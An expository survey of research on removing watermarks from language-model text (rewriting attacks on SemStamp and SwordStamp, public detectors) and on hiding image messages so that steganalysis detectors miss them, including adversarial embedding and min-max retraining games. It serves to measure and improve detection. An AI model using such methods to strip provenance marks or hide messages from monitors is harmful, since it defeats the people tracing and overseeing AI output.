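Jovanović's team and Zhang's team ran the published method on open models, with their own keys and thresholds. Their rates suggest that rewriting would often remove the watermark from Gemini's or Claude's text too, but the rates could differ if Google and Anthropic use longer texts, different settings or a better detector.

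### Limiting the attacker's effort

An attacker whose model is as good as the provider's could ask it for an unmarked text instead of rewriting a marked one. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) therefore allows the attacker only a weaker rewriting model, with 3 billion parameters against the provider's 8 billion. It also gives each attack an explicit budget, such as the number of candidate rewrites allowed for each sentence, and reports how success changes as the budget grows. The success rate is joint, like the one for images, because an attack succeeds only if the text evades the detector at a fixed FPR and another language model judges that it keeps at least 90% of its content.

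The tests included watermarks that mark the meaning of sentences. The provider's model drafts several versions of a sentence, a second network maps each version to a point in a space of meanings, and the model uses a version that falls in a region selected with the key. Rewording a sentence usually leaves it in the same region, so the attack searches for the rewrites that move it furthest. The attack may also reorder, split or merge sentences, which disrupts detectors that rely on the sentences' original positions.

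The new watermarks, SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp, use the same regions throughout a text, so order no longer matters. They also mark units shorter than a sentence and choose the draft deepest inside a region.

| Watermark | TPR before attack, 5% FPR | Joint success, 5% FPR | TPR before attack, 1% FPR | Joint success, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 93.1% | 47.9% | 84.7% | 57.7% |
| PMark | 97.2% | 46.1% | 95.6% | 57.8% |
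| k-SemStamp | 97.1% | 33.3% | 92.9% | 48.4% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 32.6% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| SwordStamp | 94.9% | 18.7% | 90.6% | 30.2% |
| k-SwordStamp | 97.0% | 10.8% | 93.6% | 20.6% |

The ranking of the schemes depends on the detection threshold. SAMark is the best of the four older schemes at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% but the worst of all six at 1%, where its detector misses more than half of the marked texts even before an attack. k-SwordStamp is the best at both rates, but the provider has to draft about 107 candidates for each sentence instead of five, and its marked text scores 4.4 percentage points lower on quality than k-SemStamp's.

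Diaa and colleagues then gave the attacker the detector and the key. With four candidates at each step, the attacker evaded k-SwordStamp's detector 29.6% of the time. At the largest budget, this rose to 85.4%, which would make the new watermark look almost useless if content were ignored. But only 46.5% of those texts kept enough of their content, so the attacker achieved both goals 39.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% for k-SemStamp.

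The limits on the attacker are sensible, but they also help keep the rates low. Someone who receives a marked document may have a good model and still want to rewrite that document. The attack also doesn't check whether a candidate preserves the content before choosing it, and an attack that did might succeed more often. All the texts were English news passages of up to about 256 tokens, so k-SwordStamp's 10.8% may not hold for essays or code.

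### A detector with a public half

Companies have usually kept text watermark detectors private because an attacker could use one to help remove the watermark. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a public detector would help an attacker and presents a watermark designed to limit the damage. The watermark has two keys, and the model uses one at random for each token. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret.

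The company's private detector combines the evidence from both keys. If the combined score doesn't reveal a watermark, a tampering test checks whether the public key's signal is suspiciously weaker than the secret key's. The two signals are equally strong on average in untouched text, but an attacker guided by the public detector mainly weakens the public key's signal. Each test wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked text, so the combined FPR is about 0.2%.

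The hardest test used attackers who know about the private checks. They get a version of the public detector that shows a score for every token, and they choose how far to raise its p-value, trying to remove enough of the watermark without unbalancing the two signals. The last column counts only texts that evade both the combined score and the tampering test.

| Attack | Evades public detector | Evades combined score | Evades both private checks |
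|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, no detector | 92.3% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Rephrasing, aiming for p = 0.01 | 99.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Rephrasing, aiming for p = 0.1 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Rephrasing, aiming for p = 1 | 100% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Word edits, no detector | 62.5% | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Word edits, aiming for p = 0.01 | 99.9% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Word edits, aiming for p = 0.1 | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
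| Word edits, aiming for p = 1 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.6% |

An attacker who edits words using the public detector appears to evade detection almost every time, regardless of when the editing stops. The true evasion rate is 8.8% if the attacker stops early, 30.7% if they stop at an intermediate point, and 0.6% if they edit as far as possible, but the attacker can't distinguish these cases using the public detector. Stopping early leaves enough of the secret key's signal for the combined score to detect, while editing as far as possible creates an imbalance that the tampering test nearly always catches.

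Rephrasing the whole text weakens both signals, so the tampering test rarely detects it. Using the detector while rephrasing cuts the attacker's failures from about 19 in 100 to about one, although Milis and colleagues describe the advantage as slight. This reduction requires a detector that returns at least a p-value for each text. With a detector that returns only yes or no, rephrasing got past the company's private checks about as often as it did with no detector. A public yes-or-no detector would therefore add little to the risk of removal, mainly because an attacker who rephrases the text without a detector already succeeds about 80% of the time.

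## Why do detectors of hidden messages do worse outside the laboratory?

Eve, who looks for messages hidden in other people's photographs, doesn't know exactly what signal to look for, as a company checking for its own watermark does. She has to learn how a message changes a picture from examples, which she usually makes herself. If those examples differ from the photographs she has to judge, a problem called cover-source mismatch, her detector can become far less accurate. In a test on photographs by three Flickr users, the mismatch raised the error from 1–3% to 33–46%. The most consistent remedy reversed most of that increase for two of the users but less than half of it for the third.

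### The standard experiment

To test a detector, researchers usually take one collection of photographs, hide a random message in a copy of each, train the detector on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, used sets of 10,000 greyscale JPEG images and 10,000 copies with messages. They hid the messages with a single method, J-UNIWARD, and tested only one message size. They report the result as an error averaged over both classes:

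error = ½ × (FPR + miss rate), at whichever threshold makes this smallest

The miss rate is the evasion rate under another name, and guessing gives an error of 50%.

Outside the laboratory, Eve rarely has training images that match Alice's photographs, and she may not know which method Alice used or how long the message is. In *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019) tested what happens when Eve gets the length wrong. The real messages used 0.4 bits per pixel. A detector trained on messages of 0.2 bits per pixel missed 82 of 500 stego images and wrongly flagged 203 of 500 covers. One trained on messages of 0.6 bits per pixel missed 188 stego images and wrongly flagged 94 covers.

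Outside the laboratory, Eve doesn't see equal numbers of covers and stego images, because nearly all photographs contain no hidden message. She also can't pick the best threshold for her photographs, because that requires knowing which of them contain messages. Giboulot and colleagues add that a real investigator can accept a missed message, but a false alarm is very serious. The laboratory error weighs the two equally, so an error of 10% could mean that the FPR and the evasion rate are both 10%, or that the FPR is 1% and the evasion rate is 19%.

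### Traces of processing and traces of a message

A camera sensor measures the light at each pixel with a small random error, independent of the errors at neighbouring pixels. These errors are generally larger at higher sensitivity (ISO) settings. The camera or an editing program then fills in missing colours, removes noise, sharpens and resizes. These steps calculate a pixel's new value from its neighbours, so the errors become related in a pattern that depends on the software. JPEG compression then rounds the result. Alice embeds her message last, typically by changing many pixels by one brightness level or, in a JPEG file, by slightly changing the numbers the file stores.

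Such small changes are hard to detect among the faces and buildings in a photograph, so most detectors first filter out the visible content. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known filter to compare photographs. For each pixel, the filter adds half the value of each of the four nearest neighbours, then subtracts the pixel's own value and a quarter of the value of each diagonal neighbour. The result is zero in an evenly shaded area, and changing one pixel by one level changes the result there by one level. But sensor noise also produces nonzero results, so a detector has to learn how much roughness, and in what pattern, is normal for a photograph with no hidden message.

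Processing a photograph changes how much neighbouring pixels normally differ. If a pixel starts one level brighter than its surroundings, the sharpening filter that Abecidan and colleagues used in one test would make it 2.25 levels brighter than its nearest neighbours. Their denoising filter would reduce the difference to an eighth of a level, which rounding will usually erase. A one-level change to a denoised photograph therefore stands out, while the same change to a sharpened one is small compared with the differences already there.

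The way a photograph was processed affects detection even when Eve has trained on photographs processed the same way. On photographs from one Canon camera at a high ISO, the neural network that Giboulot and colleagues used had an error of 0.1% after heavy denoising and 36.0% after mild sharpening, although they had trained it on matching processing in both cases. Alice can therefore make detection much harder by choosing sharpened photographs. She can also look for pictures unlike any that Eve has trained on. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* explores AI-generated images as covers for this reason.

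Cover-source mismatch causes Eve even more trouble, and a single software setting can be enough to produce it. In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues changed only the amount of denoising. The hidden messages were unusually large, so they should have been easy to find. On heavily denoised photographs, a detector trained on similar ones had an error of 0.18%, while one trained on photographs without denoising had an error of 77%. That is worse than random guessing, and it means the detector misjudged more than half of the covers and more than half of the stego images.

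### Two contests

Many steganalysts first saw the problem clearly in 2010, in a contest called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System). *Steganalysis with Cover-Source Mismatch and a Small Learning Database* (Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont, 2014) reports that the organisers gave entrants 18,000 images, in pairs with and without a message. The test included pictures from a camera that was absent from the training set, and detectors did much worse on those pictures. Giboulot and colleagues point out that the camera may not have been the only cause, because those pictures had gone through JPEG compression twice and the others only once.

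Lerch-Hostalot and Megías recount that some entrants worked around the mismatch by denoising the test pictures, which gave them approximate covers from the right source, and adding these to their training sets. An investigator could do something similar with the pictures on a suspect's hard drive, but not with only a single picture to judge.

The two ALASKA contests tried to make the pictures as varied as those an investigator might meet. The ALASKA collection covers 479 cameras and ISO settings from 16 to 51,200, and the organisers also varied the processing. Neural networks did extremely well on it, with few false alarms. Chaumont notes that the winners of the first contest drew on the idea of training one network to tell several embedding methods apart. With such a network, the investigator doesn't need to know Alice's method in advance, as long as it is in the training set.

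Giboulot and colleagues found that neural networks had not solved cover-source mismatch, although one could conclude from ALASKA that they had. A network trained on varied photographs copes with the kinds of variety it has seen, but one trained on a single source still fails badly on others.

### How far the error rises

Their earlier work, including *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (2020), by Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, used older detectors and traced mismatch to a photograph's sensor, ISO setting and processing. The 2022 experiments repeated the comparison with a modern neural network and also tested the effect of the picture's content. The table shows some of the larger effects. "Matched error" is the error of a detector trained on photographs like the test photographs.

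| What differed | Trained on | Tested on | Matched error | Mismatched error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and ISO | Nikon D610 | Canon EOS 500D | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| ISO only | ISO 160 | ISO 640 | 18.7% | 27.6% |
| Content | Smooth scenes | Textured scenes | 3.4% | 15.9% |
| Processing | Heavy denoising | Minimal processing | 1.5% | 50.0% |

Processing harms detection most. In the last row, both sets came from the same camera at the same ISO and showed the same scenes, yet the detector did no better than guessing. The earlier *Steganalysis into the Wild*, by Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas, called the effect of the sensor and ISO minor. That now looks too optimistic, since changing the camera and ISO together almost always added more than five percentage points to the detector's error.

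Giboulot and colleagues report that the largest increase in error from processing was 49 points. Several increases of about that size came from a detector trained on aggressively sharpened photographs. It had usually failed to learn to detect messages even in those photographs, so these increases are little evidence of the effect of mismatch. The detector in the last row of the table doesn't have this problem, because its error on the kind of photograph it was trained on was only 0.1%.

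Laboratory results can also mislead Eve when she is choosing between detectors. The Nikon detector was the best of five trained on single cameras, with an error of 1.6% on photographs from its own camera, but its error on photographs from the other four cameras was between 22% and 44%. Low-noise photographs are easy to judge, and a detector trained only on them learns very little about noisy ones.

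In all these experiments, the researchers did the processing themselves. Abecidan and colleagues' 2026 study is closer to real conditions, because it used photographs by three Flickr users whose editing was unknown. The researchers trained a simple detector on raw photographs from the ALASKA collection, which they had compressed with each user's JPEG settings but not otherwise edited. Its error was 38% for the user with a Sony camera, 33% for Nikon and 46% for Canon. Detectors trained on the users' own photographs had errors of 1%, 3% and 1%. JPEG settings are easy to read from a file, but matching them alone did not make the detector accurate.

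### From error to evasion rate

An average error limits the evasion rate but doesn't determine it exactly. In the last row of the table above, the matched error of 1.5% means that the FPR and the evasion rate add up to 3% at the best threshold, so neither can exceed 3%. The mismatched error of 50% means that they add up to at least 100% at every threshold. If Eve keeps her FPR at 3% or lower, the evasion rate rises from at most 3% to at least 97%.

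That calculation assumes that Eve can still set the threshold to get the false positive rate she wants. In practice she would keep the threshold from her own training photographs, and the outcome would then depend on which way the scores shift. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías published the counts for detectors used this way, with 500 covers and 500 stego images in each test. BOWS2 is another collection of 10,000 photographs, from a watermarking contest, and UED and HILL are embedding methods.

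| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UED | BOSS | BOSS | 20 | 9 |
| UED | BOSS | ALASKA | 152 | 57 |
| UED | ALASKA | ALASKA | 44 | 36 |
| HILL | BOSS | BOSS | 102 | 142 |
| HILL | BOSS | BOWS2 | 7 | 446 |
| HILL | BOWS2 | BOWS2 | 86 | 120 |

For UED, the detector's designed evasion rate is 20 out of 500, or 4.0%, but its rate on ALASKA photographs is 30.4%. Even a detector trained on ALASKA misses 8.8% of the messages there, so about 4.8 of the 26.4 percentage points of increase come from harder photographs and the other 21.6 from the mismatch between training and test photographs.

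For HILL, mismatch instead lowered the evasion rate from 20.4% to 1.4%, but the detector also flagged 89% of the innocent photographs. Alice's message would be safe in practice, because Eve would either ignore so many alarms or raise the threshold until most messages got through. An evasion rate from a mismatched detector therefore means very little without the false positive rate measured on the same photographs.

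### A network that learned the key

Some laboratory results are too good because every message was embedded with the same secret key. Embedding methods use this key to generate the random numbers that help decide which pixels to change. Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) reused a single key in *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*. Their neural network had an error of 7.4%, compared with 24.7% for the leading older type of detector. The network also seemed unaffected by differences between training and test photographs. On photographs from six cameras that were absent from the training set, its error was 5.2%, while the older detector's was 48.3%.

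The reused key explains most of this. The same key produces the same random numbers, so the messages tended to change the same pixel positions in every image. A neural network that takes in the whole image can learn those positions, which don't depend on the camera. The older detector summarised each image in statistics that mostly ignored position, so it gained much less from the reused key.

When Pibre and colleagues used a new key for each image, their network's error rose to 45.3%. A larger network had an error of 38.1%, still far worse than the older detector's. On the unfamiliar cameras, the two networks had errors of 42.1% and 49.0%, so the apparent immunity to mismatch disappeared too.

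Pibre and colleagues acknowledge this condition in the title of their paper. They warn that the mistake is easy to make with a publicly available version of the embedding program, and suspect that it also affected an earlier, encouraging study of neural networks. The 7.4% is a fair estimate for a sender who makes the same mistake, but a careful sender can change the key with almost no effort. Chaumont describes how neural networks overtook the older detectors within a few years, so the early enthusiasm for them turned out to be justified, though this experiment was poor evidence for it.

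### What the remedies recover

Steganalysts have tried to fix mismatch by training on a mixture of sources, by training on the source nearest to the suspect's photographs, and by making new training photographs that imitate the suspect's. Abecidan and colleagues compared all of these on photographs from the three Flickr users, giving each method 1,000 pairs of training images. The table shows the resulting errors.

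| Training photographs | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Same JPEG settings only | 38% | 33% | 46% |
| Mixture of eight sources | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Nearest source, chosen for the whole set | 28% | 20% | 49% |
| Nearest source, chosen for each picture | 28% | 3% | 36% |
| Adapted to the user's photographs | 8–10% | 9–12% | 25–28% |

#### Mixed training

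Training a detector on a mixture of image sources works well if the mixture includes the source of the images it will be tested on. When Giboulot and colleagues trained their network on a mixture of every kind of processing in their experiment, its error was never more than 6 points above that of a network trained and tested on the same kind. The mixture had no more images than the single-source sets, whereas older detectors had needed far more images to benefit from a mixture. But the test photographs came from the same few kinds of processing as the training images, which a real investigator can't count on.

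Abecidan and colleagues' 2022 study tested mixtures on Flickr photographs with unknown editing. The matched error was 24%, while training on 64,000 ALASKA images instead gave an error of 43%. The researchers then chose small groups of complementary sources so that every kind of processing in a large grid was close to at least one source in the group. The best of the five resulting mixtures had an error of 34% with only 11,000 images, but the other four had errors between 37% and 42%, and Eve wouldn't know in advance which to use.

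#### The nearest source

If Eve can work out how the suspect processed the photographs, she can train a detector on photographs processed in the same way. Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx (2018), in *Facing the Cover-Source Mismatch on JPHide using Training-Set Design*, first trained a classifier to identify the processing and then trained a detector for that processing. They report that this worked nearly as well as a matched detector and better than mixed training.

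In *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues measured how similar two sets of photographs are by comparing the directions in which their statistics vary most, without needing to know which photographs contain messages. They created 1,000 sources with different processing and used the measure to pick a training source for each. With 500 of the suspect's photographs, the detector's error was more than 5 points above the error from training on the suspect's own source in about 2% of cases. With ten, this happened in 24% to 45% of cases, depending on how many contained messages.

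The same measure did badly on the Flickr photographs, adding 17 to 48 points for all three users. The 2023 test had 1,000 candidate sources, and the suspect's processing always came from the same grid as the candidates. The Flickr test had only eight candidates, and nothing guaranteed that any of them was a close match. The 2% is itself a designed rate, and it depended on Eve having the right source in her collection. The picture-by-picture method in the table shows the same dependence, since it matched the ideal detector for the Nikon user but did poorly for the other two.

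#### Adapting to the photographs under suspicion

Abecidan and colleagues' newest method creates the missing source by learning a small filter that gives raw photographs the same pattern of noise as 500 of the suspect's pictures. Eve then hides messages in copies of the filtered photographs and trains a detector on the pairs. The method avoids the parts of each picture that Alice is most likely to have changed, so it works about equally well whether none, half or all of the 500 pictures contain messages.

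The remaining error of 8% to 12% for two of the users is several times the matched error, and far too high for Eve to rely on a single alarm. The method also assumes that the suspect processed all the photographs in the same way, and the filter can't reproduce resizing or more complicated editing. That might explain the poor result for the Canon user. Finally, the method assumes that Eve knows how Alice embeds her messages, so the figures measure only the effect of processing and not Eve's other difficulties.

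Adapting a detector also takes time and a good supply of pictures. Chaumont notes that in forensic work, Eve already has a fixed set of pictures and can adjust her detector after Alice has finished hiding messages. Adaptation is therefore much better suited to a seized hard drive than to a stream of uploads from strangers.

#### Declining to judge

Eve can also refuse to judge pictures on which her detector looks unreliable. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías identify such pictures by hiding an additional random message in each picture and examining the result with a second detector, trained to distinguish one message from two. The second detector should find one message if the first found none in the original, and two if the first found one. Eve sets aside pictures for which these or similar checks conflict.

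In the HILL test on familiar BOSS photographs, Eve set aside 482 of 1,000 pictures this way, which cut the error on the rest from 24.4% to 15.6%. On ALASKA photographs, she set aside 950. That is a useful warning that the detector doesn't work there, but it doesn't help her find the messages. She would now flag 19 of the 500 stego images. If nobody examines the pictures she set aside, the evasion rate is 96.2%, compared with 26.2% when she trusted the detector on every picture, although the detector then also flagged 350 of 500 innocent pictures.

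Eve also cannot assume that the remaining classifications are correct. After the checks, 127 BOWS2 photographs remained, and the detector was wrong about 90 of them, nearly always because it flagged a photograph with no hidden message. The checks miss any error that both detectors make consistently.

The number of conflicts is more useful for judging the detector as a whole. Half the share of conflicting pictures is a good estimate of the error Eve would have on equal numbers of covers and stego images. For ALASKA, the estimate was 47.5% and the true error was 48.1%. Eve can calculate this estimate without knowing which pictures contain messages, but she needs to know roughly how long the messages are. When Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained on messages half the real size, the estimate was 42.0% and the true error was 28.5%.

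### Searching real photographs online

The Flickr photographs were real, but the researchers hid the messages in them. Someone searching a website for messages hidden by other people has no way to check the detector's results, and mismatch can cause many false alarms. The HILL detector trained on BOSS flagged 70% of innocent ALASKA photographs and 89% of innocent BOWS2 photographs. On a website with similar pictures, it would flag most of them even if none contained a hidden message. A large number of alarms is therefore poor evidence of steganography, even before allowing for how rare messages probably are. Recovering a readable message would be much better evidence, but that usually requires knowing the method and the key.

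A search that finds nothing is informative only if the detector would have found a known share of the messages. Suppose a search covers n photographs, confirms no messages, and would have confirmed a share t of any that were there. With 95% confidence, the share of photographs that contain a message is then at most about

3 ÷ (n × t)

For a million photographs and a detection rate t of 96%, the upper limit is about three hidden messages per million photographs. If mismatch and missing keys reduce t to 5%, the limit rises to 60 per million.

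Eve can estimate part of t as Abecidan and colleagues did, by hiding test messages in some of the website's own photographs and counting how many her detector catches. This accounts for the website's cameras, editing and compression, but not for embedding methods she doesn't know about, and people who use those are the most likely to escape the search. Even a well-tested search therefore can't supply a realised evasion rate, because nobody knows how many messages it missed.

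## Do hidden messages built to fool one detector survive its retraining?

If Alice has a copy of Eve's detector, she can hide each message so that the detector classifies the picture as clean. In the best-known test, this raised the evasion rate from 18.7% to 99.6%. Retraining the detector on the new images cut the rate to 24.2%, but also produced more false alarms. Alice does better if she runs several rounds of retraining herself before sending anything. In one test of this approach, the retrained detector did little better than guessing.

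### Steering the changes

In a JPEG file, Alice hides her message by raising or lowering some of the stored numbers, called coefficients, by one. Modern methods such as J-UNIWARD score every possible change, with high scores where the change would leave an obvious trace. A coding scheme then finds changes that carry the message with the lowest total score. Raising a coefficient usually has the same score as lowering it, so the direction of each change is more or less random.

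Adversarial embedding uses that freedom. For each coefficient, Alice works out which direction of change would lower the detector's score, then adjusts the coding scheme to favour that direction. The scheme then tends to choose changes that make the detector more likely to classify the picture as clean. Bob can read the message in the usual way without knowing what Alice did. If Alice instead hid the message first and then altered the finished picture to fool the detector, she might scramble the message.

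Tang, Li and colleagues call their version of this method ADV-EMB in *CNN-Based Adversarial Embedding for Image Steganography* (2019). It steers the changes in only part of each picture, increasing that part from zero until the detector classifies the picture as clean. In their preprint, *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018), they call the method AMA and report the rates below.

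### Designed and realised rates for the same images

Tang and colleagues took 500,000 small greyscale pictures from ImageNet. They trained the targeted detector, a 20-layer neural network, on half of them, used another 150,000 for retraining and tested on the last 100,000. Each picture with a message carried 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient. Alice did not try to fool the two other detectors, GFR and DCTR, which were an older type that summarises each picture in thousands of statistics.

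| Detector | Whose conditions | FPR | Evasion rate, ordinary messages | Evasion rate, adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted network | Designed: Alice has Eve's detector and Eve never updates it | 17.5% | 18.7% | 99.6% |
| GFR | Realised, if Eve uses a detector Alice didn't target | 31.6% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| DCTR | Realised, if Eve uses a detector Alice didn't target | 36.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% |
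| Targeted network, retrained | Realised, if Eve has examples of the new images | 27.4% | not tested | 24.2% |

The method nearly guarantees the 99.6% evasion rate. Alice keeps adjusting each picture until this detector classifies it as clean, so the other 0.4% are the pictures for which adjustment failed. The figure shows that the search nearly always succeeds, but not whether the pictures would fool any other detector.

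GFR and DCTR missed about 40% of the adversarial messages, but they were poor detectors to begin with. The adjustment raised the evasion rate by only 9.8 percentage points against GFR and 3.8 against DCTR. Alice still gains something against a detector she has never seen. The published version attributes this to different detectors having similar weaknesses, and suggests that a sender who doesn't know Eve's detector could target a good one of her own instead.

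The drop in the evasion rate from 99.6% to 24.2% slightly overstates the benefit of retraining, because the false positive rate also rose from 17.5% to 27.4%. Eve could return to 17.5% by ignoring 36% of her alarms at random, but she would then miss about 52% of the hidden messages. Raising the threshold should work better, so the evasion rate at the original false positive rate is between 24% and 52%. Both false positive rates are far too high for a large channel where hidden messages are rare.

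Alice therefore keeps part of her advantage. The retrained detector's error, averaged over covers and stego images, was 25.8%, compared with 18.7% for a detector trained and tested on ordinary messages. An ordinary message of 0.3 bits per coefficient gave an error of 25.3%, so adversarial embedding lets Alice send about a third more at the same risk. The advantage was smaller when Tang and colleagues hid messages directly in pixels. Before retraining, the targeted detector missed every message at 0.4 bits per pixel, but after retraining, adversarial embedding raised the error by only about two percentage points over an ordinary method.

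The length of a message can matter more than the adjustment made to fool the detector. At 0.1 bits per coefficient, the detector's error after retraining was 47.5%, close to guessing, but it was already 44.0% for messages without the adjustment. Short messages mostly survive retraining because they are hard to find anyway.

### Why retraining helps Eve

Ordinary embedding picks the direction of each change almost at random, while adversarial embedding more often picks directions that lower one detector's score. A network trained on enough examples can learn to recognise this tendency. Tang and colleagues show this by steering the changes in a fixed share of every picture, instead of stopping once the targeted detector is fooled.

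| Share of coefficients open to steering | Evasion rate, targeted detector | Average error, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary embedding) | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 49.2% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 87.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 96.2% | 18.7% |
| Just enough for each picture | 99.6% | 25.8% |

When half of the coefficients can be steered to fool the targeted detector, the evasion rate against it is over 96%, but the sender has no advantage left once the detector is retrained. Steering only as many coefficients as each picture needs gives a higher evasion rate and leaves the sender better off after retraining, because most pictures need very little steering. About 19% evaded the detector with none, and another 58% needed it in at most a fifth of their coefficients.

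The adjustment can even make Alice's messages easier to detect than ordinary ones. When Tang and colleagues steered 30% of the coefficients and used the same positions in every picture, the retrained detector's error was 14.6%, compared with 18.7% for ordinary messages. The network had learned the positions from the examples, as in the reused-key experiment. Fixed positions made little difference when Alice steered only as many coefficients as she needed to fool the original detector.

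Chaumont warns that targeting a weak detector can be totally counterproductive for Alice, presumably because she learns little from its blind spots about what a good detector would notice. Steganographers had long distrusted designing against a single detector for a similar reason. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Model-Based steganography, which was designed so that hiding a message left the distribution of individual coefficients unchanged. It turned out to be easier to detect than an older method, F5, for anyone who looked at how neighbouring values varied together.

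### Taking turns

After Eve retrains, Alice can target the new detector. The 2018 experiment simulated five rounds of this. In each round, Alice made images to fool Eve's latest detector, and Eve then trained a new detector on images of that kind.

| Round | Evasion rate before Eve retrains | Evasion rate after Eve retrains | FPR after Eve retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
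| 2 | 98.3% | 26.2% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 22.9% | 23.5% |

Tang and colleagues concluded in 2018 that whoever moved last had a great advantage in every round. The table also shows that Alice made no lasting progress. Eve's average error after retraining was 25.8% in the first round and 23.2% in the fifth, so Alice was slightly easier to catch after four more rounds.

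The published version replaced this experiment with a three-round one and dropped the conclusion about the last move. In the new experiment, Alice targeted a detector trained on ordinary images and on the adversarial images from all earlier rounds. The new conclusion is that adversarial images remain harder to detect than ordinary ones, which is also true of the five-round results.

Tang and colleagues also tested each detector from the three-round experiment on images from the other rounds. A detector trained only on third-round images had an error of 27.8% on images from that round, 26.9% on those from the first and 30.6% on those from the second. They infer that the images contain similar changes in every round. This helps Eve, because her training examples may not have to come from the exact version that Alice is using.

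### Preparing for several detectors at once

In the five-round experiment, Alice attacked only the newest detector each time. Bernard and colleagues propose that she keep all the detectors and choose images that do well against whichever detector is best at catching them. Alice can do this on her own computer before she sends anything, by playing both sides of the game.

She starts with an ordinary stego image z₀ and a detector f₀ trained to recognise such images. In each round, she makes a new version of the image that targets the newest detector. She then scores every version so far with every detector so far, where a higher score means that the image looks more like a stego image. For each version she notes the highest score that any detector gives it, and she keeps the version for which that highest score is lowest. After doing this for a whole collection of images, she trains another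 detector on the chosen versions and adds it to the set. In round k the rule is

chosen image = arg min over z in {z₀, …, zₖ} of [ max over f in {f₀, …, fₖ₋₁} of f(z) ]

The "max" means that Eve uses her best detector, and the "min" is Alice's choice given that Eve will do so. Suppose Alice has reached the second round, with two detectors, three versions of one picture, and the following invented scores.

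| Version | Score from f₀ | Score from f₁ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₀, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| z₁, made to fool f₀ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| z₂, made to fool f₁ | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If Alice considered only the newest detector, f₁, she would send z₂, and Eve could easily catch it with the old detector. The min-max rule chooses z₁ instead, but f₁ would still flag z₁ at a threshold of 0.5. The rule finds the least bad version available, which may not evade every detector.

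The rule is deliberately pessimistic because it lets Eve pick the best detector for each picture, when a real Eve wouldn't know which one that was. Bernard and colleagues also assume, following Kerckhoffs, that Eve knows Alice's method and the length of her messages.

#### How much Alice gains

Bernard and colleagues tested the approach with J-UNIWARD as the starting method, messages of 0.4 bits per coefficient, and the network Xu-Net as the detector. For JPEG images at quality 75, Xu-Net's error rose from 7.1% to 20.7% over eight rounds, an average of 1.7 points a round. At quality 95, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% over three rounds, an average of 8.6 points a round.

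At quality 95, the retrained detector was barely better than guessing. If 49.2% is the lowest error at any threshold, the FPR and the evasion rate must add up to at least 98.4%, so an Eve who keeps her FPR at 1% would miss at least 97.4% of the messages. At quality 75, the retrained detector still works fairly well.

The 20.7% can't be compared directly with the 25.8% in the earlier study. Both studies used J-UNIWARD, JPEG quality 75 and messages of the same relative length, but the error for ordinary messages was 7.1% in the min-max study and 18.7% in the earlier one, so something else about the tests must have differed. It is slightly better to compare the increases in error, which were 13.6 points over eight rounds of min-max and 7.1 points from a single round of adversarial embedding.

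At JPEG quality 75, Alice's improvement extends beyond Xu-Net. In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, an earlier account of the method, Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) also tested a detector based on GFR statistics, which Alice had not targeted. That detector's error rose from 10% to 23%, almost exactly as much as Xu-Net's.

Bernard and colleagues also prove that the process converges. For any given picture, adding detectors to the set can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, and scores have an upper limit, so the highest score must settle at some value. They do not prove that this value is low. The result also covers only the detectors that Alice assumes Eve might have. Bernard and colleagues say that a mismatch between those and Eve's real detectors can be "devastating", and that the whole history of steganography is about that mismatch.

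#### A flaw in the attack

Two years later, *Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) reported a significant flaw in this combination of min-max and ADV-EMB. When each round's new images were tested on every detector trained so far, they fooled only the newest one, and the older detectors still classified them as stego without any retraining. ADV-EMB produces each version of an image to fool a single detector, and the min-max rule can only select from those versions.

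Eve could exploit this by keeping her old detectors and flagging a picture if any one of them flags it, though she would also get the false alarms from all of them. Alice can respond with Backpack, which adjusts the costs to lower the scores of a whole set of detectors together. Bernard and colleagues report that min-max produces more secure images with Backpack than with ADV-EMB. The 20.7% from the earlier attack may therefore understate what a sender can now achieve against a retrained detector.

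### Who moves last in practice

In the experiments, Eve retrains on each of her turns, with as many correctly labelled examples as she needs. Outside the laboratory, she may not know that a new method exists. The pictures that fool her detector look clean to her, so she has no reason to retrain and no examples to retrain on. The evasion rate could stay near 99.6% for as long as she uses the detector that Alice targeted.

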